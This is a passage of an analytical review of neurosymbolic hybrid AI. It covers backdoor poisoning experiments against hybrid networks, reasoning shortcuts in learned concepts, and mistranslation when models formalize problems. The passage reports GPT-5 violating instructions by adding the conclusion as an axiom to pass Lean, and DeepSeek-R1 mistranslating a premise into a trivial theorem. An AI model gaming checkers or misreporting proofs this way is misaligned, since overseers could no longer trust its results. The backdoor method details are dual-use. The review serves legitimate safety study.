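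The attacker corrupted 10% of the training examples by adding a trigger to the image, such as a small patch in a fixed place, and replacing the correct answer with the attacker's target. The attacker could not alter the second digit or the program. On images without the trigger, both versions remained about 98% accurate on this task, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

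Corallo and colleagues also derived a ceiling on the attack's success from the rules. They call it the reachability of the target t:

R(t) = max over z of Pr[K(z, c) = t]

Here z is the symbol that the trigger makes the network output, c is the trusted information that the attacker can't change, and K is the program. R(t) is the share of cases in which the program outputs t when the attacker chooses the most useful z. If the target is 0, the trigger can make the network read every image as 0. The product is then 0 whatever the second digit is, so R(0) is 1. If the target is 24, the attacker can make the network read every image as 8, but the product is 24 only when the second digit is 3, about one time in ten. No two digits multiply to 13, so R(13) is 0. The ceiling assumes that the trigger always makes the network output the same symbol.

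The table gives the ceiling for six targets and the success rates Corallo and colleagues measured with the patch as the trigger.

| Task | Attacker's target | Ceiling | Success against plain network | Success against hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 10.2% | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0% | 59.9% | 0% |
| Matching clothes | T-shirt | 60.5% | 99.4% | 58.8% |
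| Driving | go forward | 100% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Driving | go forward and stop | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

(The 59.9% is an average over five runs with very different results, so the attack probably failed to take hold in some of them.)

In the clothing task, the network identifies a garment in an image, and the rules require it to suit the same season as a second, named item and to go on a different part of the body. The T-shirt attack worked almost every time when the second item was trousers, sandals, sneakers or a bag, and never with the other six items. In the driving task, the network recognises 21 features of a traffic scene, and the rules derive what the car should do. The rules always blocked the contradictory command, but they gave almost no protection against a wrong command to go forward. All the symbols came from the image, so the attacker could supply a set of features from which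 the rules would correctly conclude that the car should go forward.

The network learned the backdoor despite the rules. Triggered images formed their own cluster inside the hybrid's network even when the attack failed. The cluster was visible with only 1% of the training data corrupted, a smaller share than in the plain network. This supports premise 3, because the fault stayed in the weights while the rules blocked some of its effects. However, a backdoor is a fixed response to a trigger. A system with a divergent aim might look for another route when the rules blocked the first, which this experiment did not test.

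The hybrid did much worse when the attacker wanted any wrong answer instead of a particular one. In the addition task, the patch succeeded 93% of the time against the hybrid and 98% against the plain network. When the trigger was a subtle warping of the image, the attack succeeded 86% of the time against the hybrid and 56% against the plain network. The hybrid's neural network would read a 5 as a 6, for instance, and its program would then use the wrong digit in an otherwise correct addition. The hybrid resisted attack better in the multiplication task, but Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible answers, not to any inherent robustness of the hybrid.

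The same addition program had held the patch attack to 10% when the attacker's target was 13. In the earlier notation, S is the set of sums the program can produce from a given second digit. If F is only the answer 13, the network has to output one particular digit to reach it. If F is every wrong sum, F contains nearly all of S. The interface was identical in both cases, so it makes little sense to call an interface safe without saying which failure it is safe against.

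### Where each argument claims too much

A network alone might well produce an invalid proof or a product of 13, but the hybrid cannot. Premises 2 to 4 are nevertheless true of AlphaProof, since its network selects the proof steps, any aims it has learned lie in its weights, and Lean checks only form. Premise 5 is false of invalid proofs, because validity is a matter of form, so the conclusion doesn't hold for them. Premise 1 also fails for the contest problems, because people wrote the formal statements and Lean's library defined the terms.

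Premise 5 is therefore a claim about which faults matter in a particular use, and it has to be defended case by case. It is plausible for the clinic, where the worst errors involve the wrong illness or the wrong patient, but much less plausible for a mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true.

A sceptic could reply that the faults that matter most for safety are deception and divergent aims, not invalid proofs. This is reasonable if the sceptic names those faults beforehand. But if the sceptic stops counting a fault as important whenever a rule turns out to catch it, no experiment could count against the argument.

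Designers also have some control over whether premise 1 is true. The ceiling of 10% for the target 24 depended on a second digit that didn't come from the network, and Corallo and colleagues suggest adding more trusted information of this kind. The clinic could have the doctor select the drug from a list instead of having the network read its name. The network would no longer determine that symbol, so its confusion of Celexa with Celebrex could not reach the prescription.

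The interface position has the opposite weakness, because "it depends" is compatible with any result. If a hybrid fails, defenders of the position can always say the interface was bad. The position is informative only if they state before the test which failures a given interface excludes.

Reachability shows that this is possible, at least for small tasks whose rules and inputs people can list in full. Even then, the forecast depends on knowing how the system will be used. A designer who assumed that all ten second items in the clothing task were equally common would have forecast a ceiling of 40% for the T-shirt, well below the 58.8% that the attack achieved. In the driving task, reachability is either 0 or 1, so it shows which commands are possible but not which of those are easiest to induce.

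Hong and colleagues make a similar but cruder forecast for agents that use language models by separating the rules that a program can enforce from those it can't. A company can at least use this division to work out which promises it can make before it deploys the agent.

Accuracy tests are a poor substitute for such forecasts. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* compared purely neural systems on image and speech tasks with hybrids written in Scallop, a language that allows a network to be trained through a logic program. The hybrids were more dependable on tasks with well-defined arithmetic and large inputs, but not on all tasks. Some had learned shortcuts, and these were easier to attack even though they were as accurate as the alternatives, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

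A forecast for one component may also not cover the whole system. Marra and colleagues list as an open problem establishing when guarantees about individual components extend to the complete system, including the ordinary software around it. The clinic's program might rule out an overdose within any single prescription but still allow one across two prescriptions written on the same day.

### The disputed questions

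The three positions lead to different expectations on six questions.

1. Do the symbols that a network learns keep the meanings that the rules assume, including on inputs unlike its training data?
2. When a person or a model translates a requirement into a formal language, does the result say what its author meant?
3. Can search and planning correct a network's misjudgements, or do they mostly explore the options that the network already favours?
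4. Does a checker remain reliable when training rewards a model for getting outputs past it?
5. Can symbolic limits on actions stop a misaligned system from doing harm through the actions that they still allow?
6. Do hybrids fail on different cases from mainstream language models, or do they share the same weaknesses?

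## Whether learned symbols mean what the rules assume

A network can learn the wrong meaning for a symbol even if nobody attacks it and every answer in its training data is correct. This can happen when the network turns an image into concepts, rules turn the concepts into an answer, and the training data include labels for the answers but not for the concepts. Developers often train these systems this way because concept labels are expensive. A recording of a human driver shows when the car stopped, but somebody has to mark every pedestrian and red light by hand.

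The standard test case is the addition of two handwritten digits. A network outputs probabilities for the digit in each image, a program adds the digits, and each training example gives only the total. In DeepProbLog, the framework from the backdoor experiment, the probability of an answer y for an input x is

P(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), over all combinations of concepts c with b(c) = y

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to the combination c, and b is the rule that turns concepts into an answer. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct answer. If the images show 4 and 5, reading them correctly achieves this, but so does reading them as 3 and 6, or as any of the eight other ordered pairs that add up to 9. Only the rest of the training data can rule out the wrong readings.

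Sometimes the training data rule out very few wrong meanings for the symbols. Marra and colleagues imagine training a network on sets of three images, each showing a digit, with the sole requirement that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that reads every image as 0 always satisfies this requirement, since 0 + 0 = 0.

### Counting the wrong readings

Let a be the map from the true concepts to the concepts that the network outputs. If the network reads everything correctly, a is the identity, so a(c) = c. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, study the other maps that fit the answers equally well, which they call reasoning shortcuts. In the simplest case, a shortcut is any map a other than the identity for which

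b(a(c)) = b(c) for every c in the training data

More examples of the same combinations cannot remove a shortcut, because it already gives the right answer on all of them.

Suppose each input is two images of binary digits, and the same network reads each image separately. The answer is the exclusive-or of the digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. There are only four maps from {0, 1} to itself, so we can check them all. The table also includes the rule "and", which gives 1 only when both digits are 1.

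| How the network reads a digit | Exclusive-or answers for 00, 01, 10, 11 | "And" answers for 00, 01, 10, 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly (identity) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 (swap) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Always as 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Always as 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

If the rule is exclusive-or, swapping 0 and 1 gives the same answers as reading the digits correctly on all four inputs. The network may therefore learn to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, and no test of its answers will reveal the error. If the rule is "and", only the correct reading gives the right answer on all four inputs.

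The same check works for any small task. If A is the set of maps that the network can represent and D is the set of concept combinations in the training data, the number of shortcuts is

N = Σ 1[b(a(c)) = b(c) for every c in D] − 1, over all a in A

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and subtracting 1 removes the identity. The rule b matters, as the table shows, but so do D and A. If the training data for "and" never include the pair 11, a network that reads everything as 0 also gets every answer right. If the network reads both images together, it can map any pair to any other pair, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps instead of four. Exclusive-or then has 15 shortcuts, because each pair has one other pair with the same answer (2⁴ − 1). "And" has 26, because the three pairs with the answer 0 are interchangeable (3³ − 1). It was reading the digits separately that made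 "and" safe.

A quicker test exists for a network that reads k images separately with the same weights. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) present it in their overview of the field, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, drawing on earlier work by Wang and colleagues. A rule passes if repeating a symbol k times gives a different answer for each symbol. Addition passes because doubling different digits gives different totals, but exclusive-or fails because 00 and 11 both give 0. If a rule passes, the error rate on concepts is at most the k-th root of the error rate on answers, up to a constant factor. An answer error of 1% on pairs therefore still allows a concept error of the order of 10%. Passing also doesn't help if the training data leave out the repeated pairs. "And" passes, but without 11 in the data, a network that reads every image as 0 still gets every answer right.

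### Pedestrians read as red lights

Marconato and others illustrate the danger with a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. "Or" is "and" with 0 and 1 exchanged, so a network that reads both concepts from one image again has 26 shortcuts. With one of them, the network outputs "red light" whenever the image shows a pedestrian. The car still stops when it should, and would do so even if the training data covered every combination of pedestrians and lights.

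Suppose a developer reuses the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that the ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency. A pedestrian steps into the road, and the network outputs "red light" but not "pedestrian". From this output, the rules correctly conclude that the ambulance may go. Both sets of rules are right and the network's behaviour has not changed, but the new rules depend on a distinction between red lights and pedestrians that the old ones never required.

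As the 2026 overview states, the shortcut does no harm if a user needs only correct answers to the original task. It does harm when someone relies on the symbols themselves. If the car stops for a pedestrian but explains that it stopped for a red light, the explanation is false even though stopping was right. A formal proof that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true doesn't cover people the network labels as red lights, and a shield that depends on the same network would have the same gap.

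### Shortcuts in experiments

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested three kinds of hybrid. DeepProbLog applies the rules whenever it computes an answer. The semantic loss applies them only during training, by penalising the network for concepts and answers that conflict with them. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true.

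They first trained networks on two tasks, finding whether three bits have an odd or even sum and adding two handwritten digits. The training data for both tasks contained every possible combination. They trained networks until they had 30 of each kind that fitted the answers almost perfectly. On the three-bit task, all of these had learned a shortcut. On addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog networks had learned one, compared with 82.9% of those using the semantic loss and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks.

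When they forced the networks to read each concept separately, the share fell to zero in all six cases. This fits the arithmetic above. Reversing two bits leaves their exclusive-or unchanged, but reversing three changes whether their sum is odd or even, so a single reader for all three bits cannot learn to reverse them and still answer correctly.

Separate reading stops being enough when the data are selective. A second addition task used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The network can then confuse even digits with odd ones and still get the totals right, because 3 + 9, for example, equals 4 + 8. The table gives F1 scores on test data, first for answers and then for concepts. (An F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when a network misses something and when it reports something that isn't there.)

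| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Entropy term | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy term and concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| Both, plus reconstruction | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the concept scores are close to zero, although guessing among ten digits would give about 10. These networks can tell the digits apart, but they have learned to consistently assign the wrong value to almost every digit.

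*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* provides independent evidence from a task called Pathfinder, in which a system decides whether a line connects two dots in a small image. The network outputs 1,024 possible dots and 1,984 possible connections between neighbouring points, and a program checks whether they form a path. The researchers plotted these outputs and found that the network produced much the same circuit for every image and switched a single dot on or off to signal its answer, so it had not learned to trace lines.

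The hybrid and a plain network each got 73% of the answers right, but tiny adversarial changes to the images removed 97% to 99% of the hybrid's accuracy, compared with 71% of the plain network's. One task cannot establish that the shortcut caused this weakness. The hybrid had one advantage: people could plot its symbols and see the problem, which they couldn't do with the plain network because it had no named dots or connections.

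### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to label concepts as well as answers. If annotators label every possible combination of concepts, the network can fit the labels only by giving each symbol its intended meaning. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts, and with fewer labels, a flexible network may fit the labelled cases and still misclassify concepts in the others. In the even-and-odd task, concept labels alone produced almost no improvement in two of the three systems.

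An entropy term takes much less effort to apply because it needs no labels. It penalises a network that uses some concepts far more often than others, which discourages it from reading everything as 0. It can't detect a network that swaps 0 and 1, because that network still uses both equally often if the true digits are balanced. It can also push a network to overuse a concept that really is rare, such as pedestrians on a motorway. In the table, the entropy term alone improved the concepts of only one system, and that system's answer score fell by 16 points. Combined with concept labels, it worked well for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, but less well for the semantic loss, where a separate neural layer produces the answers.

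Reconstruction requires a second network to redraw the image from the first network's concepts. If the first network reads both 3 and 5 as 4, the second can't reliably redraw the original digit, so training discourages the confusion. Reconstruction doesn't rule out a swap either, because each digit still has its own symbol. The 2026 overview describes the method as impractical for street scenes, where redrawing a pedestrian first requires separating the person from the background.

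Training on several tasks at once can work very well. In the 2023 study, networks received only three pairs of digits and had to give the sum, the product or both. With sums alone, the concept scores of all three systems were zero. With products alone they were between 38 and 78, and with both they were at least 98. This approach requires a second set of answers and the choice of a second task that removes the right ambiguities.

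An example from the 2026 overview shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the training data are two pairs of digit images labelled with their sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings of the four images fit, and only one of them is correct. If the labels also include whether the first digit is larger than the second, 15 readings remain. If they include the product instead, four remain. Marconato and colleagues state that the product leaves only the correct reading, but exchanging 4 and 5 changes neither the sum nor the product. With the sum, the comparison and the product together, only the correct reading remains.

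Developers can sometimes change the rules instead. In the driving example, they could add a rule that a light is never red and green at once. If the training data include scenes with a pedestrian near a green light, a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights would then break this rule. Developers cannot do the same for addition, because any extra restriction would make the rule wrong.

These remedies work less well on real images. The 2023 study trained DeepProbLog on frames from real drives, with 21 concepts such as "obstacle" and "road clear" and four possible actions. It also tested two alternatives.

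| System | Action score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog trained on actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts learned from labels and then frozen, with rules on top | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept labels, with a learned final layer instead of rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by three. Even with labels, no system got much above 60, partly because annotators had marked the concepts for left turns badly. So shortcuts probably explain the gap between 39 and about 61, but not the rest of the shortfall. The last row is awkward for the hybrid, since a network with no rules did better on both scores than DeepProbLog with concept labels. (It could also use extra, unlabelled concepts of its own, and nothing prevented it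 from giving contradictory commands.)

According to the 2026 overview, researchers have tried four kinds of remedy on these driving scenes, including concept labels, entropy terms and prototypes, and none has removed all shortcuts. The prototype method needs only a few labelled examples of each concept, and the network classifies a new image by its distance from those examples. In theory this can replace full labelling, but only if the concepts form clearly separate clusters.

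### Finding out which symbols are uncertain

If no practical remedy removes a shortcut, a hybrid can at least indicate which of its concepts the training data did not determine. Most hybrids do this badly because they assign each concept's probability independently. In the exclusive-or task, for example, images of 1 and 0 have the answer 1, which supports the readings 10 and 01 equally. A network that expresses this uncertainty by giving each digit a 50% chance of being 1 also assigns 25% each to 11 and 00, which both lead to the wrong answer. Training on answers therefore favours confidence in one reading, even if it is the wrong one.

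A method called bears, described in the 2026 overview, trains five to ten networks to give correct answers while using different concepts. In the driving case, one network might read pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse, but all of them have to recognise green lights. Their averaged predictions are therefore uncertain about pedestrians and red lights but confident about green lights. Annotators can use this uncertainty to decide which concepts to label first, which reduced the number of labels needed in experiments, although the method doesn't correct any symbols itself.

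A tool called countrss estimates N before anyone trains a network. It assumes that the network reads each concept separately, because the calculation would otherwise be far too large. So a low count for a task is no reassurance about a network that reads the whole image at once.

### Whether pretrained models supply better concepts

Developers can also take concepts from a model already trained on large collections of images and text. Such a model learns what "pedestrian" refers to from descriptions of pictures, not from a rule about when to stop, so it has no particular reason to confuse pedestrians with red lights. In one version, a pretrained language model proposes concept names, and a second model that handles both images and text links those names to what a network has learned. This avoids manual labelling, but Marra and colleagues warn that the hybrid may inherit the pretrained models'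 misunderstandings along with their knowledge.

The 2026 overview also gives reasons for caution. It cites 2025 work by Debole and colleagues on the risk that labels from these models add substantial noise to training, and 2025 work by Wüst and colleagues that found the models can get even basic concepts wrong.

Noise of this kind may still be easier to deal with than a shortcut. If a pretrained model misses one pedestrian in twenty, the car will sometimes fail to stop in tests, and developers will notice, whereas a shortcut produces no wrong answers in the original task. However, if developers then train the pretrained model on answers alone, a shortcut can achieve the same loss as a correct reading, so the loss does not preserve the concepts' original meanings. Freezing the concepts avoids this but may make the answers worse. The driving table gives a rough idea of how much worse, since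 the system with frozen concepts had the lowest action score, though its concepts came from human labels and not from a pretrained model.

### Meanings that change under attack

The backdoor experiments of Corallo and colleagues show that symbols can be right on ordinary inputs and wrong on others. In their addition task, the second digit was given as plain data, so subtracting it from the total always gives the first. The uncorrupted examples therefore allowed no shortcut in which the network reached the right total while misreading the first digit, and the hybrid was accurate on ordinary images. When a trigger appeared in the image, however, the network read the digit as whichever value came closest to achieving the attacker's goal.

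Corallo and colleagues also tried three kinds of trigger besides the patch. One of them failed against both systems in the arithmetic tasks. With the patch and the other two, attacks aimed at a particular total succeeded at least 84% of the time against the plain network and at most 10% of the time against the hybrid. In the driving task, the rules blocked the contradictory command to go forward and stop, whichever trigger was used, but gave little or no protection against commands they allow. The patch, for example, made the car stop 98% of the time with both systems.

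When the attacker wanted a total of 0, the attack succeeded 97% of the time if the trusted second digit was 0, and never otherwise. But the network doesn't receive the second digit as input, so it presumably classified the image as 0 in the failed attacks too. The hybrid would then have given a wrong total, though not the one the attacker wanted.

In the multiplication task, the hybrid's resistance to attackers who would accept any wrong answer depended heavily on the trigger. These attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time with one trigger, 13% with another and 52% with a third, though the last figure varied widely between runs. The rules were the same each time, so the difference must come from what the network learned.

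Concept labels might not prevent these attacks. Corallo and colleagues let the attacker corrupt only the final answers in the training data, but they note that an attacker who could also corrupt concept labels might evade the rules with symbols that are consistent but wrong.

Correct rules and correct answers do not guarantee that the symbols are correct, even when the uncorrupted training data allow only one interpretation of them. A developer who wants to reuse a car's pedestrian detector in an ambulance has to check its output against images in which people have marked the pedestrians, including images unlike those in the training data.

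## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Mistranslation is a risk in any hybrid where a language model turns a question into logic and a solver answers it. Two 2023 systems, LINC and Logic-LM, worked this way. In LINC, a language model writes the premises and the conclusion in first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "every", "some", "not" and "if", and the theorem prover Prover9 then looks for a proof. Logic-LM passes its translations to external solvers. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) connect this division of labour with the weakness of earlier models. They report that GPT-4 succeeded only 10–15% of the time when it had to translate and prove in one go. They add that work on such systems has focused on whether the answers are right, and much less on whether successful proofs rest on faithful translations.

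### One reversed arrow

Suppose someone gives the system two premises, "Every penicillin is an antibiotic" and "Doxycycline is an antibiotic", and asks whether doxycycline is a penicillin. A faithful translation of the premises is

∀x (Penicillin(x) → Antibiotic(x))

Antibiotic(doxycycline)

The solver can prove neither that doxycycline is a penicillin nor that it isn't, so the right answer is "uncertain". Now suppose the language model reverses the arrow in the first line:

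∀x (Antibiotic(x) → Penicillin(x))

The solver applies this rule to doxycycline, combines it with the second premise and derives Penicillin(doxycycline). Each step is valid, but the conclusion is false, because doxycycline belongs to a different family of antibiotics. The same error also prevents the solver from deriving the true conclusion that amoxicillin is an antibiotic from the premise that it is a penicillin.

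A sound checker made ε zero in the earlier formula for the share of accepted proposals that are wrong. Here ε is still zero for the formal question, but for the question in English it depends on how often the language model produces a mistranslation that has a proof.

### Whether models bend the translation to get a proof

A model that writes both the translation and the proof could also mistranslate to make the proof easier. Kim and colleagues call this formalization gaming, and count an unfaithful translation as gaming when it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not. Their definition is based on outcomes, so it doesn't settle whether the model mistranslated on purpose.

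Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem has premises in English and a conclusion to classify as true, false or (in FOLIO only) uncertain. The models had to invent their own predicates and write every premise as a Lean axiom, so no library limited what they could assume. If Lean rejected the code, the model received the error messages and could try again, up to three attempts in total. The researchers ran every condition three times.

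In one-pass generation, the model wrote axioms, theorem and proof together. In the baseline condition, it could choose its answer. In the directed condition, it had to prove a given answer or report failure, and each problem ran twice, once in each direction. The nudged condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the worked example of a model reporting failure.

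Lean accepted 87–99% of the one-pass outputs, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming among them. When the models could choose their answer, they answered "uncertain" on 27–43% of problems, and 94–98% of their "true" and "false" answers were right. When told to prove a conclusion that didn't follow, they mostly reported failure.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, checked the translations behind 124 wrong answers and judged 95 of them faithful. Among the other 29, the most common error was adding a plausible fact that the premises did not state (11 cases). Two reversed a conditional. The nudge may have had some effect, because 17 of 49 translations were unfaithful with it and 12 of 75 without it, but these numbers are small.

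The directed runs provide another test, because if a model proves a conclusion both true and false, its two translations should differ, and at least one must be unfaithful. This happened on 7 to 11 FOLIO problems in each condition, mostly because the problems themselves were faulty. One includes the premises that James works in the lab and that he doesn't, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Excluding the faulty problems reduced the count to between zero and four. In Multi-LogiEval, models proved a conclusion both true and false on 3 to 11 problems per condition, partly because some questions were ambiguous.

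The two-stage version did worse. In the first stage, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem without a proof. In the second, it received this text and the original English, with an instruction to supply a proof without changing the axioms or the theorem. The table compares this version with the baseline.

| Model and problems | Accuracy, one pass / two stages | "True" or "false" answers that were right, one pass / two stages | Same answer in all three runs, one pass / two stages |
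|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, FOLIO | 85% / 70% | 94% / 71% | 94% / 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, FOLIO | 87% / 76% | 94% / 78% | 92% / 68% |
| GPT-5, Multi-LogiEval | 72% / 59% | 98% / 91% | 82% / 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Multi-LogiEval | 71% / 66% | 97% / 83% | 83% / 65% |

GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, despite being instructed not to. Kim and colleagues set aside two of these because the problems were faulty, and had the judge classify the remaining 105. In 59, GPT-5 had stated the conclusion as an axiom. It added common knowledge in another 17, added made-up facts in 13 and introduced a contradiction in 12. GPT-5 seems to have done this mainly after attempts without added axioms failed. On problems where it added axioms in only some runs, it needed an average of 2.06 attempts in those runs and 1.31 in the others.

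DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked text. Its errors came from mistranslating premises in the first stage. Comparing the stages cannot reveal these errors because both stages contain them. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule that connects winning in a place with winning at the event held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the event, identical to the conclusion, after writing in its reasoning that this "would make the theorem trivial". It then answered "true", the expected answer. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then rejected that axiom as illegitimate and answered "uncertain".

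So DeepSeek-R1 was marked correct despite its unfaithful translation, which the judge missed. There may be more mistranslations behind correct answers than anyone counted. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six errors it had missed and some false alarms. They also note that they tested only two models and did not try stronger pressure to cheat. The two-stage design may have provoked the fabrications, since a model that found a bad translation in the second stage could not go back and fix it.

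The two failures need different treatment. A program could insert the locked axioms itself and take only the proof from the model, so any axioms GPT-5 added would never reach Lean. In the earlier notation, this would make S and F disjoint for added axioms. No such rule excludes DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, because detecting it would require interpreting the English premise.

### A good plan for a different task

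Planners depend on translation in the same way. Most use a language called PDDL, which splits the description into two files. The domain file describes the possible actions, such as loading a truck or driving it. The problem file lists the objects, where everything starts, the goal, and sometimes a quantity to minimise. If a user asks for the cheapest delivery and the model writes a problem that minimises time, the planner may return an excellent plan for the fastest delivery instead.

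A mismatch between the formal statement and what was meant is hard to notice. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025) divides failures in planning problems written by language models into four types: the text cannot be read, the planner cannot load the problem, the planner finds no plan, or the planner finds a plan for the wrong task. The first three are relatively easy to detect because something visibly stops working.

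*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built to catch more of these errors. People supply the domain file, and a language model writes only the problem file. A program checks that the problem file uses declared objects and known predicates, a planner solves the problem, and a separate validator checks the plan. Finally, a language model compares the file with the English description. If any check fails, the first model receives the details and tries again, up to three attempts in total.

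Afterwards, Rosa and colleagues compared the accepted files with reference files from the benchmarks, ignoring differences in object names. They found that passing the pipeline's checks and matching the reference "can diverge substantially". Their main runs used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, but the pattern was the same with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The pipeline often accepted the files these models wrote, but agreement with the references varied more, especially on problems with durations or numerical quantities.

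Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since two files can describe the same task with different facts. Rosa and colleagues could test whether the files meant the same thing for a few domains, but could compare only the files' structure for the others. On the other hand, templates generated many of the English descriptions from the reference files, and real users write less uniformly. The same model also wrote and criticised the files in the main runs, so it could easily have misread a sentence the same way twice.

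Results are better for narrower tasks. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), which covers goals for testing video games, reports high correctness for current models, with some subtle errors. A goal is only one part of a problem file, and a tester who watches the game can see when the plan is for the wrong goal.

### Why AlphaProof could live with bad translations

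AlphaProof's training set contained far too many machine-translated statements for anyone to check. Hubert and colleagues measured the translator's quality on 50 IMO problems and 50 Putnam problems, all from contests held between 1962 and 2022. Their supplement lists the problems but gives no score for them. Even a very good score would be weak evidence about how well a model translates something like a hospital's dosing policy, because contest problems are short, self-contained and carefully worded.

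AlphaProof could learn from mistranslated problems too, and the way it chose problems limited the harm further. According to the supplement, a scheduler gave full weight to statements it classed as interesting, a tenth of that to undecided ones, a thousandth to those fully proved, and none to those AlphaProof had disproved. A problem that mistranslation had made false therefore dropped out once AlphaProof disproved it, and one that had become trivial rarely came up again after it was proved. None of this helps a user who wants to know whether a particular theorem is true.

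### Open problems with easy formal versions

The clearest evidence that mistranslation causes problems in practice comes from a library of formalized problems maintained by Google DeepMind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that the library contains 7,559 statements in Lean, 1,642 of which are open conjectures. AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements. When people inspect the results, they mainly find misformalizations, which are formal statements that don't faithfully express the original problem.

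Misformalized statements can account for most of a prover's successes even if nearly all the statements are right. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 open problems in a library contain mistakes that make them easy. If a prover solves all 20 and five of the 980 genuine problems, 20 of its 25 successes are spurious. This share shrinks as the prover gets better at hard problems, but for now an unexpected proof of a famous conjecture is a reason to reread the formal statement.

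In an early case from 2022, a reader of an OpenAI announcement about theorem proving noticed that the formal statement of one exercise had an f where it should have had a g, so that an assumption about one function applied to another. Polu (2022), who had worked on the project, agreed that this made the statement "much easier than the original one". The proof was still valid for the statement as written. The error was human, since student contractors had written the formal statements.

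The same thing nearly happened with research problems. Boris Alexeev used a prover called Aristotle to prove the library's version of Erdős Problem 124, a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement contained an unintended extra assumption. Aristotle's proof happened not to use it, but Lean would have accepted one that did. *h1* (2026) describes another prover that settled two open conjectures from a list called Written on the Wall II, both after their statements were corrected.

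Maintainers of the Google DeepMind library have fixed 291 misformalizations so far. About 83% were errors of meaning or misrepresentation introduced in translation, while others began in the English text. Attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 showed that its published wording left out several necessary conditions, including that a number k is greater than 3 and not a power of two. An exact translation of that wording would presumably not have stated what Erdős had in mind.

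How much these errors matter depends on who uses the result. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, says that some of its statements are probably misformalized but are still useful for comparing language models. That seems reasonable, because every model is tested on the same statements. But a mathematician who wants to cite one of the proofs has to check the statement first.

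### Catching mistranslations

One remedy is back-translation, in which a model turns the formal statement back into English, without trying to improve it, and compares the result with the original. *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used this method to build a benchmark of 5,560 problems. Several general-purpose models each back-translated every candidate statement and judged whether it matched the original, and Yu and colleagues kept only the statements that every model approved. A prover then tried to prove the negation of each statement, because a statement whose negation can be proved is false and so probably mistranslated. Finally, 12 experts, who were IMO medallists or of that standard, reviewed what was left.

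| Stage | Share of translated statements remaining |
|---|---|
| Lean can read the statement | 92.4% |
| All the models judge it faithful | 32.7% |
| The prover fails to refute it | 30.1% |
| Human experts accept it | 21.7% |

Passing Lean's grammar check is clearly weak evidence that a statement means what was intended. Back-translation removed almost two thirds of the statements that had passed, although some of these may have been faithful, since one dissenting model was enough to exclude a statement. It is more worrying that the experts rejected 28% of the statements that had passed every automatic check.

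These translators and judges date from 2025 or earlier, so a current pipeline would probably do better. But the method is weaker on difficult material because the judges, like the translators, may misunderstand the original. The judges unanimously approved about 30% of translations of school competition problems, but only 4.63% in one collection of more advanced problems.

Human review cost $6.89 per statement and took 22 days, which is practical for a benchmark or a single important theorem. But it is less reliable than one might hope. A reviewer who knows both Lean and the mathematics must approve contributions to the Google DeepMind library, and outside experts audited the first version before its release, so most of the 291 errors presumably got past at least one human reader.

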